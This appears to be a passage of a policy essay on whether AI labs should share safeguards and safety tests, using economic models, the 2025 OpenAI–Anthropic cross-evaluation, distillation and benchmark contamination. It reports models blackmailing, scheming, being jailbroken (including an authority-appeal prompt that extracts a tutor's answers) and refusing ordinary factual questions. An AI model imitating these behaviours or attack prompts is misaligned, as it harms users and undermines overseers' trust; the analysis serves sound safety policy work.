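Economists usually assume that a public good depends on the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other cases. A flood wall is a weakest-link good because its lowest section determines how well everyone is protected. A search for a cure is a best-shot good, since one success is enough and the best effort determines the result. Hirshleifer found that, compared with what the usual theory predicts, voluntary contributions come much closer to the ideal in the weakest-link case and fall further short in the best-shot case. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with people and saw the expected pattern.

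Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied the idea to computer security. In the model, each participant compares its own benefit from a reliable system with the cost of its own effort. The following example uses Varian's method with invented numbers.

Suppose three labs each value a safe outcome at 4 and pay 1 per unit of safety effort. The chance of a safe outcome is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the effort that counts. A lab acting alone stops adding effort when its marginal benefit, 4e^(−x), falls to the marginal cost of 1, at about 1.39 units. The chance of a safe outcome is then 75%.

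| Effort that counts | Labs acting separately | Best result for the labs together |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort, or the best single effort | 75% | 92% |
| Weakest effort, identical labs | 75% | 75% |
| Weakest effort, one lab values safety at 2 | 50% | 70% |

When one lab's effort can protect everybody, the other two have no reason to add to it, and the result falls well short of 92%. Under the weakest-link rule, labs can't free ride, because any lab that does less lowers the result for itself too. But this is reassuring only if the labs are alike. If one lab cares half as much about safety, it will stop at 50%, and any further effort by the others would be wasted.

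The weakest-link rule also doesn't make labs consider the public. If people outside the labs valued a safe outcome at 12 in total, the best level for everyone would be 87.5%, yet the three identical labs would still stop at 75%. They could settle lower, because no lab gains by exceeding the others' effort. Varian suggests that a legal standard of due care can help by giving everyone the same level to aim for and making those who fall short liable.

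Finding a new safeguard is largely a best-shot problem if the discoverer shares it, and so is writing a good test. Applying a safeguard against misuse is closer to a weakest-link problem, because an attacker will look for the least protected model that is capable enough. Accidents depend on every lab to some extent, since each model adds its own risk. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) studies intermediate cases, in which low or high contributions matter more than others without alone determining the outcome. Most real safeguards probably belong among these cases.

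If labs all care about safety to a similar degree, Hirshleifer's result suggests that they will neglect discovering new safeguards more than using them. This is a reason to fund research and test design jointly. Safeguard use needs a minimum level that even the least willing lab must meet.

### When secrecy leads to a safeguard

The argument that companies need secrecy to justify their investment can be made precise with another example. All of the numbers are illustrative.

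Suppose there are two labs, A and B, and only A can build a certain safeguard, at a cost of c = 10. Each lab that uses the safeguard reduces expected harm by b = 4 for each lab, since a disaster at either would hurt both, and by e = 6 for the public. If customers can see that A is safer than B, A takes business worth p = 7 from B. They can see this only if both labs take a shared test.

| Arrangement | A's gain before costs | A's cost | Does A build it? | Net total if built |
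|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, with a shared test | b + p = 11 | 10 | Yes | 4 |
| B copies it free | 2b = 8 | 10 | No | 18 |
| Both use it and split the cost | 2b = 8 | 5 | Yes | 18 |
| Secret, with no shared test | b = 4 | 10 | No | 4 |

If the safeguard is secret and the test is shared, A makes a profit of 1. B saves 4 because A's model is less dangerous, but loses 7 in business to A. That transfer doesn't change the total, which is 4 + 4 + 6 − 10 = 4.

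If B can copy the safeguard, both labs use it and neither looks safer than the other. A would gain only 8 from a safeguard that costs 10, so A doesn't build it, and nobody gets the far larger total of 2 × (4 + 4 + 6) − 10 = 18. Defenders of secrecy are right about this case. But if the labs split the cost, each pays 5 and gains 8, and the total is 18.

A has a stronger incentive to build the safeguard under secrecy than under free copying when b + p is greater than 2b, that is, when p is greater than b. The business A would win from B has to be worth more to A than the harm A would avoid if B also used the safeguard. With n labs that all affect one another equally, p has to be greater than (n − 1)b. A third lab would raise A's gain from free copying to 12, which is enough for A to build the safeguard and give it away.

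The commercial case for secrecy also depends on the shared test. Without one, customers can't tell that A is safer, so p is zero and A gains 4 from spending 10. A company that hopes to profit from a private safeguard has good reason to support a common way to measure safeguards, even if it never tells anyone how its own works.

Another solution is for A to own the safeguard and license it to B for a fee. Under secrecy, A ends up with 1 and B with −3. Under a licence, A would get −2 plus the fee and B would get 8 minus the fee, so both prefer a licence at any fee between 3 and 11. The fee is like the payment that persuaded the large firm to accept a common standard. A patent could protect the licence, but a patent application has to explain the invention, which may be unwise for a safeguard that attackers want to defeat.

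No arrangement between the labs accounts for the public's share of the benefit. If the safeguard cost 20, it would be worth building because the total benefit is 28, but the labs would lose money on it because their joint gain is only 16. Only public money, liability or a legal requirement would then get it built.

Two changes to the example make secrecy look worse. Suppose first that attackers switch to B's unprotected model, so the safeguard prevents no harm until both labs have it. A then gains only p = 7 from secrecy and doesn't build the safeguard. If p were also raised to 12, A would build it and the total would be −10, because the labs would have paid to move attackers and customers from one company to another.

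Running costs are also a problem for sharing. If each lab had to pay 5 to run the safeguard, each would get 3 when both ran it, before the cost of building it. A lab that dropped it while the other kept it would get 4. This brings back the prisoner's dilemma, and splitting the cost of building the safeguard won't solve it. The labs would also need a way to check that both still use it.

### If labs spend the safety on speed

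The example assumes that B's model becomes safer when B copies the safeguard. But B could respond by releasing its next model sooner or cutting other precautions, much as a driver with better brakes might drive faster. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a case in which every company learns about a safety breakthrough, yet several years later the systems they deploy are as risky as before. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* presents the same puzzle and supposes that the breakthrough works for many systems with a fairly small loss of performance, so the lack of improvement need not come from a bad safeguard.

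Suppose B trades a fraction s of the added safety for speed. If the labs split the cost, the net total is 18 − 14s, which is more than the 4 from secrecy as long as s is less than 1. A's profit is 3 − 4s. A would get 1 by keeping the safeguard secret, so it prefers to share only if it expects s to be less than one half. Distrust of B can therefore stop A from sharing even when sharing would make the world safer.

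The best-known model of how much safety a lab would give up to win a race is by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that in this model, the firm with the highest score wins, and safety effort lowers a firm's score. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its level of safety. The result is the same race to the bottom that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield described.

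*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends this model to races between two states in which luck can matter. When luck has no effect and both sides know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by "enmity" (how much a side minds its rival's success), up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.6, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.5 and a 50% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to about 83%.

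This result supports the worry about copying if the copied safeguard also improves the rival's performance and so narrows the lead. A training method that makes a model more reliable might do this. A classifier that only blocks questions about pathogens probably wouldn't, unless the lack of one was keeping the rival from releasing its model. Emery-Xu and colleagues don't model the copying of a safeguard, so applying their result to it is an inference.

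Their work also bears on shared capability tests, which let rivals see how close they are and can therefore slow a race or speed it up. In the 1950s the United States greatly overestimated the Soviet missile programme and hurried to catch up, though by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Better information might have prevented this. But the Americans learned from the launch of Sputnik in 1957 that they were a close second in space, and they sped up. In the model, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless small leads are very likely to decide the winner. In an AI race where small leads are that decisive, comparable capability scores could be dangerous, but comparable tests of safeguards would reveal much less about who is ahead.

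Emery-Xu and colleagues also found a reason to be less optimistic about weakest links. Labs invest less in safety when the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's, because each lab then receives less of the benefit of its own effort. With enmity at 0.9 and no information about capabilities, their formula implies that safety effort is 45% lower when both labs' safety counts equally than when only the winner's counts.

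Other models are more favourable to sharing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* studies when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state isn't very capable, the lagging state holds back from deploying unless it catches up. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) examines the effect of making inputs such as computing power cheaper for AI developers. This can improve safety, depending on whether safety or performance increases faster with computing power. If one developer cares much more about safety than the rest, subsidising that developer can be better than subsidising its competitors. The people running a common fund for safeguards would face the same choice about whom to help.

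*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a case in which extra computing power for safety also speeds up capability research. A rule that raises spending on safety still lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 59%, without any cut in capability research. When safety research is also less productive and its results carry over poorly to later models, the rule lowers the risk only from 98.6% to 98.1%.

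*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes a requirement for safety work from a limit on speed. In the paper, three labs divide their computing power between customers, safety and capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain, but the lab that arrives first is more likely to win the commercial prize. The labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule on research spending, they would take 69 months.

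In Gan's main scenario, racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule that made every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety would lower this to 53.6%, while the common rule on research would lower it to 4.1%. If one lab slows alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so most of the benefit depends on a rule that binds everyone. Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings immediately and in full, because no lab could then get ahead. This is nearly the reverse of the fear that sharing speeds up a race, but it concerns capability research, and real labs are very unlikely to publish that way.

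These figures are useful for comparing policies but shouldn't be treated as forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs spend half their computing power on research. None of these models uses data on what labs did after they received a competitor's safeguard. The models make it plausible that a lab would trade some of the added safety for speed, but they can't be used to estimate how much.

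### Whether buyers pay for safety

The other number that determines the worked example's result is p, the amount of business that a visibly safer lab wins from its rival. There is little direct evidence that buyers pay more for a safer frontier model. Most of the evidence concerns incentives in general or the behaviour of a few companies.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a reason to expect a small p, since many possible harms fall on people other than the customer. Felstead accepts that developers may have some profit motive for safety if their customers demand it or they fear costly regulation.

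For some safeguards p may even be negative. OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers versions of their models that refuse fewer questions, which suggests that some scientific customers see refusals as a drawback. If A's safeguard drove away business worth 3, A would gain only 4 − 3 = 1 from building it in secret. A rule that made both labs use the safeguard would remove this loss, because customers could not avoid the safeguard by switching to the other lab.

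OpenAI's complaint that its pause put it at a disadvantage also suggests that it did not expect customers to reward its caution, since a company that did would have less need to bind its rivals. The subscribers' lawsuit over the alleged slowdown suggests that some customers value speed, although four plaintiffs are not a representative sample. Both cases concern delay, which customers notice at once, but a company might lose no business by using a classifier that almost never blocks a legitimate question.

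The strongest example of a positive p is a safeguard that also makes the product more reliable, such as one that stops an agent from deleting a customer's files. For protections against mass harm, p is probably smaller than b, at least until the law or insurers make customers care.

With a shared safeguard test, researchers could check this by comparing models with similar prices and abilities to see whether corporate customers moved towards the one with the better score. Estimating b would still be much harder, because it depends on how likely a disaster is and how badly a disaster at one company would hurt the rest of the industry.

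## What rivals can learn and copy

Copying is usually partial, unlike in the worked example of two labs, where B either copied A's safeguard completely or learned nothing about it. How much a rival can copy depends on what it sees. A company that takes part in a shared test may hand over software, questions, scores, records of failures or the examples used to train a classifier, and some of these are much more useful to a rival than others.

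### What each part of a test reveals

| What the company shares | What a rival learns about its safeguards | Basis for this judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Almost nothing | Evidence from public harnesses |
| Questions and scoring rules | Which harms the test's author takes seriously | Reasoning |
| Overall scores | Whose protection is stronger, but not why | Mostly reasoning |
| Detailed failure report | Which requests get through, and in what wording | Evidence from the 2025 joint evaluation |
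| Model answers in bulk | Some trained refusals, along with abilities | Mixed evidence |
| Classifier design | How to build a similar classifier | Evidence from published designs |
| Classifier training data | Most of what it needs to reproduce the classifier | Mostly reasoning |

A developer's classifiers run on its own servers and are not part of the harness, so a competitor can read all of Inspect's code without learning how OpenAI or Anthropic blocks a request. However, a harness can reveal how to get better performance from a model. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, it used a text-only harness built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of all transcripts, and *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's models almost certainly struggled with tools because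 of this harness. A harness tuned to one company's models therefore has some commercial value, but it is not a safeguard.

Companies can learn a little more from scores. A company that sees a rival's model refuse more hazardous biology prompts than its own, while answering more harmless ones, learns that a better result is possible but still has to work out how to achieve it.

A rival can learn much more from a failure report. It can try the prompts in the report on its own model, and the pattern of failures may suggest what the other company's training covered and missed.

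Training data is probably the most revealing item. Developers commonly build a classifier by further training a language model on examples labelled harmful or harmless. Every frontier lab already has a suitable model, so a rival would mainly need the labelled examples, especially the difficult ones near the boundary between harmful and harmless. By contrast, the score at which a classifier blocks content is of little use to a rival without that classifier, because another classifier's scores would mean something different. These judgements are based on how classifiers work, not on a documented leak.

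The labs worry most about people who see the information in the lower rows of the table. Anthropic and OpenAI fear that outside evaluators working in their offices could take proprietary information to rivals, according to unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies have discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Another person told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what labs regard as crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions.

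OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire can give those firms access to saved versions of models, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Assessors bound by confidentiality may see this material without passing it on. A competitor running a shared test from outside needs little of it, as OpenAI and Anthropic showed when they tested each other's models.

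### The 2025 joint evaluation

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. Both ran the tests through an application programming interface (API), which developers use to send requests to a model. They exchanged results to catch misunderstandings and published separate reports on 27 August.

| | OpenAI testing Anthropic | Anthropic testing OpenAI |
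|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini |
| Access | Public API | Public API |
| Safeguards relaxed | Some filters outside the model | Some filters outside the model |
| Main subjects | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, false statements, scheming | Misuse, sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation, evading oversight |

Both companies described the relaxed safeguards only as external filters that would have interfered with the tests. Relaxing them let each company see how its rival's model behaved with less protection, but it also meant the tests revealed little about the filters themselves, which a competitor would have found harder to study than the model's ordinary refusals.

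OpenAI (2025) found that Claude was very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. In one test, a user tried to extract a password that the model had been told to keep secret, and Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000.

Claude did somewhat worse than o3 and o4-mini in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, which put 60 forbidden questions to the models in about 20 variations each. The Claude models were most vulnerable when a question asked how people had done something harmful in the past. But OpenAI's staff read many of the apparent failures and concluded that errors by the automated grader explained most of the gap. The grader often marked a polite redirection as a failure because it did not look like a blunt refusal.

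On factual questions with web browsing turned off, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. As a result, they made few false statements, but they also gave fewer correct answers. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more false ones.

To test for scheming, OpenAI and Apollo Research ran 13 scenarios that tempted a model to deceive somebody, 100 times each. In one, the programming task was impossible, and a model could appear to finish it only by lying. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, and OpenAI found almost no overall difference between its own models and Anthropic's.

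Anthropic's tests also had mixed results. Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with misuse. The latter two gave detailed help with improvised bombs and attacks on sporting events, often after a simple direct request. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy. In a scenario designed to elicit blackmail, o3 blackmailed someone in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to modify the scenario for these two models, so their rates can't be compared with those of the other models.

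o3's caution also led it to refuse inappropriately in about 4% of Anthropic's transcripts, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. The scenarios were extreme, so ordinary users would probably have seen different rates.

The companies warned against ranking their models by these results. OpenAI had developed many of its tests by looking for weaknesses in its own models, which could make other companies' models look better. Anthropic's harness put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, and Anthropic left out o3-pro because the model did not work with the API that Anthropic's tools best supported. Both companies tested models rather than finished products such as ChatGPT, which have further protections.

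Both companies said they had learned about their own models. Anthropic found weaknesses in OpenAI's models that largely matched what OpenAI was already working on, including cooperation with misuse and sycophancy. OpenAI also valued tests in areas it had not emphasised, such as whistleblowing. Anthropic gained new evidence about its models' robustness and how well they followed instructions, and found ways to improve its own tests. Both reported progress in newer models, but neither credited a particular fix to the other's findings. The exercise is therefore stronger evidence that rivals can find problems in each other's models than that cross-testing leads to fixes.

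A competitor could learn from OpenAI's report, in some detail, how the models failed. In one test, the model had to act as a mathematics tutor without giving away answers. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to outside authority but sometimes accepted a claim that the rules had changed during the conversation. OpenAI's o3 was instead vulnerable to appeals to authority. In the most effective prompt, a supposed fellow tutor calmly asked for the full solution in order to evaluate the model's teaching. A competitor could add these prompts to its own tests, but it wouldn't learn how Anthropic had trained Sonnet to resist appeals to authority.

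The exchange was also unequal in one respect. OpenAI's report quotes Opus 4's reasoning, including a passage in which the model identified an attack and then revealed the password anyway, but Anthropic couldn't use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. Two companies can therefore agree to the same kind of access and still reveal different amounts, depending on what their APIs return.

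Anthropic expects such exercises to remain a small part of its work, because they take a lot of organising and require expertise in unfamiliar models. Bowman and colleagues think that publishing test materials could reach more developers. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run but thought more standardisation would make the next round easier. Neither company cited leakage as a reason to stop, but a company worried about it might not say so in a joint announcement.

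### Access for a competitor

In the weeks between running the tests and publishing the results, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy* reports that Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model without approval.

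OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare it with its own models, according to a *Wired* report summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. It compared their coding, their writing, and their answers to prompts about self-harm, defamation and sexual abuse of children. The comparisons helped OpenAI adjust its own models' behaviour, according to sources quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. OpenAI therefore learned from Claude's safety behaviour through an ordinary developer account, without a shared standard or a joint test.

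Anthropic promised to keep API access open to OpenAI for benchmarking and safety evaluations. OpenAI called such evaluation industry standard and regretted losing its wider access, since Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. The promise shows that Anthropic intended safety testing to continue, but not that access was uninterrupted. The dispute also shows how hard it is to enforce limits on how a model's answers are used, because the same answers can serve a safety test, a product comparison or a training set.

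The two companies later tried to put the arrangement into a contract. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that earlier that year they had negotiated a legally binding agreement to test each other's models. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Each would also have promised not to keep the other's data.

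That promise mainly addresses training, since a company can't train its model on answers it has deleted. Its engineers will still remember what they learned, such as that a rival's model resists a certain attack. Strict deletion would also make results harder to check, because nobody could go back to the transcripts in a dispute. A workable contract would probably let the companies keep scores and a limited record of failures, but the wording of the actual contract isn't public.

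Accounts differ on what became of the agreement:

- A person familiar with the talks didn't know whether the companies had concluded it before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and both companies declined to comment, according to SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*.
- Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described it as still under negotiation in late September.
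- Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, an article for investors, passed on a second-hand claim that the companies had abandoned it for unknown reasons.

All three rely on The Information's reporting, directly or through others, so they aren't independent evidence. The original headline says only that the companies "neared" a deal, so they probably did not sign one, but neither has confirmed this.

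Ehsan argues that cross-testing shows the best-equipped competitor a model's abilities, guardrails and weaknesses. This concern applies more to unreleased models, which this agreement excluded, than to models the competitor can already use. He also argues that if a rival warns a company about a danger and the company releases the model anyway, the warning becomes evidence against the company in court. A company's lawyers might therefore resist cross-testing even if nothing could leak. But this liability is also a reason to support cross-testing, because a company is more likely to act on a warning if it expects to be held responsible for ignoring it.

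### Distillation

A company can also copy a model's behaviour without seeing how it works. In distillation, it collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Ehsan notes that a safety tester with API access already has access to such answers.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude on a large scale, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with it.

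| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. These are claims by competitors, and outsiders can't check the account records behind them. Anthropic also had a policy interest, because it used the episode to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China.

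The figures allow a rough comparison with safety testing. One part of Anthropic's 2025 study used about 1,000 conversations in which the tested model took 16 turns, and another 250 conversations of 80 turns. If the model took half the turns in the longer ones, it gave about 26,000 answers in total. The alleged campaigns together collected about 600 times as many exchanges. But DeepSeek's share was only about six times as large, so a company could learn something useful from not much more data than a big safety test produces. The content of the answers matters as much as their number, and answers to prompts about bombs and delusions are poor material for teaching a model to program.

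Anthropic warned that distilled models were unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is certainly true of safeguards outside the model. Training a model on Claude's answers does not copy Anthropic's server-side classifiers, account monitoring or access limits, so the new developer has to build its own.

Trained refusals are different, because they appear in the answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers and found that the copies produced less toxic text than the models they started from. The copies had picked up some of ChatGPT's caution along with its style. But a company that collects only answers about programming will collect very few refusals, and one that wants a model that refuses less can delete any it finds.

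Further training can also weaken a model's existing refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues showed that even training on ordinary, harmless examples made models more willing to answer harmful requests. A developer that trains a well-protected open model on programming answers from another company's model could therefore end up with a less protected model than it started with.

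Tests of models from DeepSeek, one of the accused companies, are consistent with Anthropic's warning. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. The result doesn't show that distillation caused the difference, since DeepSeek may have put less work into refusals.

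Distillation is therefore a stronger reason to protect a model's outputs than to avoid shared tests. It lets a rival copy some of what gives a lab its commercial advantage without most of the safeguards, which is bad for the public. A shared test adds little to this risk if its rules limit queries and forbid training on the answers.

### Safeguards that companies have given away

Several developers have deliberately published safeguards, making it possible to see what others do with them. In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a classifier that sorts prompts and responses into categories of harm. Inan, Upasani, Chi and colleagues explained in *Llama Guard* (2023) that they trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on about 14,000 labelled prompts and responses. Meta published the model's weights and the list of categories but kept the labelled examples private.

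In 2024, Nvidia researchers trained Meta's Llama Guard further on conversations they had labelled themselves, and released the new classifier and the data under the name Aegis. Nvidia did not have to build a classifier from scratch, and other developers got a second free one. Meta lost little that outsiders can see, since it sold neither Llama Guard nor access to it.

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a content classifier with versions of 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. It takes a written policy as input and reasons about whether content breaks it, so users can change the rules without retraining the model. Most classifiers instead learn fixed rules during training. OpenAI based the model on Safety Reasoner, an internal tool it did not release. The company acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better on complex risks.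 Early testers included Discord, SafetyKit and Tomoro.

Anthropic has given away a method rather than a model. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues described how to build a classifier from written rules:

1. The developer writes a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content, for example ordinary chemistry and chemical weapons.
2. A language model uses the rules to write many prompts and answers of both kinds.
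3. The developer varies these, for example by translating them or adding known jailbreaks.
4. It trains one classifier on prompts and another on answers, so that the second can stop an answer while the model is still writing it.

Anthropic did not release its production classifiers or their full training data. But the method lets a competitor create its own training data by writing rules and having its own model generate the examples. The competitor would still need experts to decide where to draw the line between medicine and weapons, and to test whether the classifier's decisions match it.

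The published numbers also help a competitor decide whether such a classifier is worth having. The 2025 version increased refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. A company that spends $100 million a year on running its models would pay almost $24 million more, even if it got the design for free.

A year later, Anthropic published a cheaper design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). A small classifier checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Anthropic reported that the system used one-fortieth of the computing power of a simpler version that examined every exchange in full, and that it refused only 0.05% of real traffic. This paper may matter more to a reluctant competitor than the first. In the earlier example, each lab gained 4 from running a safeguard that cost 5, so each had a reason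 to drop it. Any design that cost less than 4 to run would remove that reason.

The known users of these shared tools are mostly online platforms, software companies and developers of other safety tools. There is almost no public evidence that a frontier competitor has replaced its own classifier with one of them. That may be because the leading labs already had similar systems, or because companies rarely announce that they have copied a rival. Attackers can also read published designs, which is a separate drawback.

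### How much copying costs and how much it protects

A shared test of ordinary refusals does very little harm to the company whose model is tested. Competitors with a developer account can already study those refusals, as OpenAI did with Claude, and knowing what a model refuses doesn't reveal how the company trained it. A detailed failure report does more harm, mainly because it can embarrass the company or help attackers before the company fixes the failures.

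Publishing a classifier design could lose its maker an advantage with customers, but there is little sign that this has happened. Anthropic published an improved design a year after the first, and would have had good reason not to if the first paper had hurt its business. However, companies have chosen to release general-purpose classifiers and methods while keeping the examples and settings behind their own production systems, so their experience is little evidence of what they would lose by sharing those. Felstead counts the rapid adoption of effective safety techniques among the benefits of sharing between labs, and a maker does lose little by sharing a safeguard that wins it no business.

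The public gains most when a safeguard reaches a company that lacks adequate protection, can afford to run the safeguard and controls the servers its model runs on. A smaller developer with an online service fits this description. The gain is smaller for a leading lab that already has a good classifier, and smaller still for open-weight models, because their users can leave the classifier out.

Most of this protection can spread through designs, general-purpose classifiers and failure reports, without the maker's production data. The main exception is protection that depends on expert knowledge of biological and chemical weapons, which small developers can't easily produce and nobody should publish. For those hazards, a competitor that has the method may still be unable to protect its users as well.

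## Whether tests and safeguards still work once they are widely known

Wide use can weaken a test or a safeguard even if no competitor profits from copying it. Test questions can end up in the training data of the models they are meant to measure, and models can learn to recognise a test. Attackers can study a safeguard that many companies use. When several labs rely on one evaluator, one mistake by that evaluator can affect them all.

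### Test questions in the training data

A benchmark becomes misleading once models have seen its answers, a problem called contamination. The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a capability test of 500 programming tasks taken from public software projects that developers also use to train their models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that every frontier model tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions.

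OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, over 15 turns per task. GPT-5 could see the correct fix and kept changing its prompts to get the other models to produce it. For the strongest cases, a judge model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. Opus quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. Gemini reproduced the fix, down to the line numbers, when given only a task's identification code.

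Such memories are especially useful on badly written tasks. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned, so correct solutions that used another name failed. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score on the 500-task benchmark. On one of them, its reasoning showed that it recalled an unstated parameter from the software's release notes.

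OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice later the same year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken. Of the 731 public tasks, a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken, and software engineers found 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. Pro's main fault is bad tasks. OpenAI had checked it for contamination in February and found only a few cases, which were much milder than those in Verified.

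It is still unclear how models did so well on Pro. Frontier models reached 80.3% on the public tasks. If 27.4% of those tasks are broken and 72.6% are sound, at least 7.7 points of that score came from broken tasks. Some of these have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. Models may have passed others by copying. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped Pro because some models took solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

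Safety benchmarks can become contaminated in the same way. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, describes a training collection that contained the test questions from PL-Guard, a manually labelled set of Polish safety examples. PL-Guard would otherwise have been the ideal outside test for the classifier. The developers found the overlap by searching their training data for exact copies of each benchmark's questions before reporting any scores. Without this check, they would have unknowingly reported a misleadingly high score. Only four of the six public benchmarks they had chosen were still usable, some only after they removed the overlapping questions.

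*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) gives weaker evidence of a wider problem. The study tested ten classifiers from seven organisations, including Meta's Llama Guard, and reports that performance fell by as much as 57.2% on new prompts that did not come from public benchmarks. Contamination is one possible cause. The new prompts may also have been harder, or of a kind that the classifiers had not learned to handle.

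Contamination is a more serious problem for tests of safeguards than for tests of dangerous knowledge. If the prompts from a refusal test leak into training data, the score overstates safety, and the developer may release a model that it should have held back. Leaked answers to a virology exam make the model look more dangerous than it is, so the developer may add protections that it didn't need.

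A developer can also train a model to do well on a known test without copying its prompts, for example by writing thousands of similar ones. A model that learns from this to refuse every request for help with nerve agents has become safer, even if its developer only wanted a better score. But the score is misleading if the model has learned to refuse only requests worded like those in the test.

OpenAI recommends precautions such as password-protecting test files and strictly filtering training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) groups types of contamination by the remedy that fails against them, which helps in comparing precautions.

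| Remedy | How it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Canary string | A unique marker in the test file tells developers to leave it out of training data | Someone reposts the questions without the marker |
| Password protection | Programs that collect web pages can't read the file | Someone posts the unlocked file |
| Search for exact copies | The developer compares its training data with the test | The data contains a paraphrase or translation |
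| No web access during the test | The model can't look up the answers | The model already knows them from training |
| Privately written questions | The answers have never been online | The developer keeps the questions after a test and trains on them |

OpenAI expects to rely more on private questions. In its GDPval test, experts in each field write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the work. OpenAI calls this approach resource-intensive.

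### Models that recognise a test

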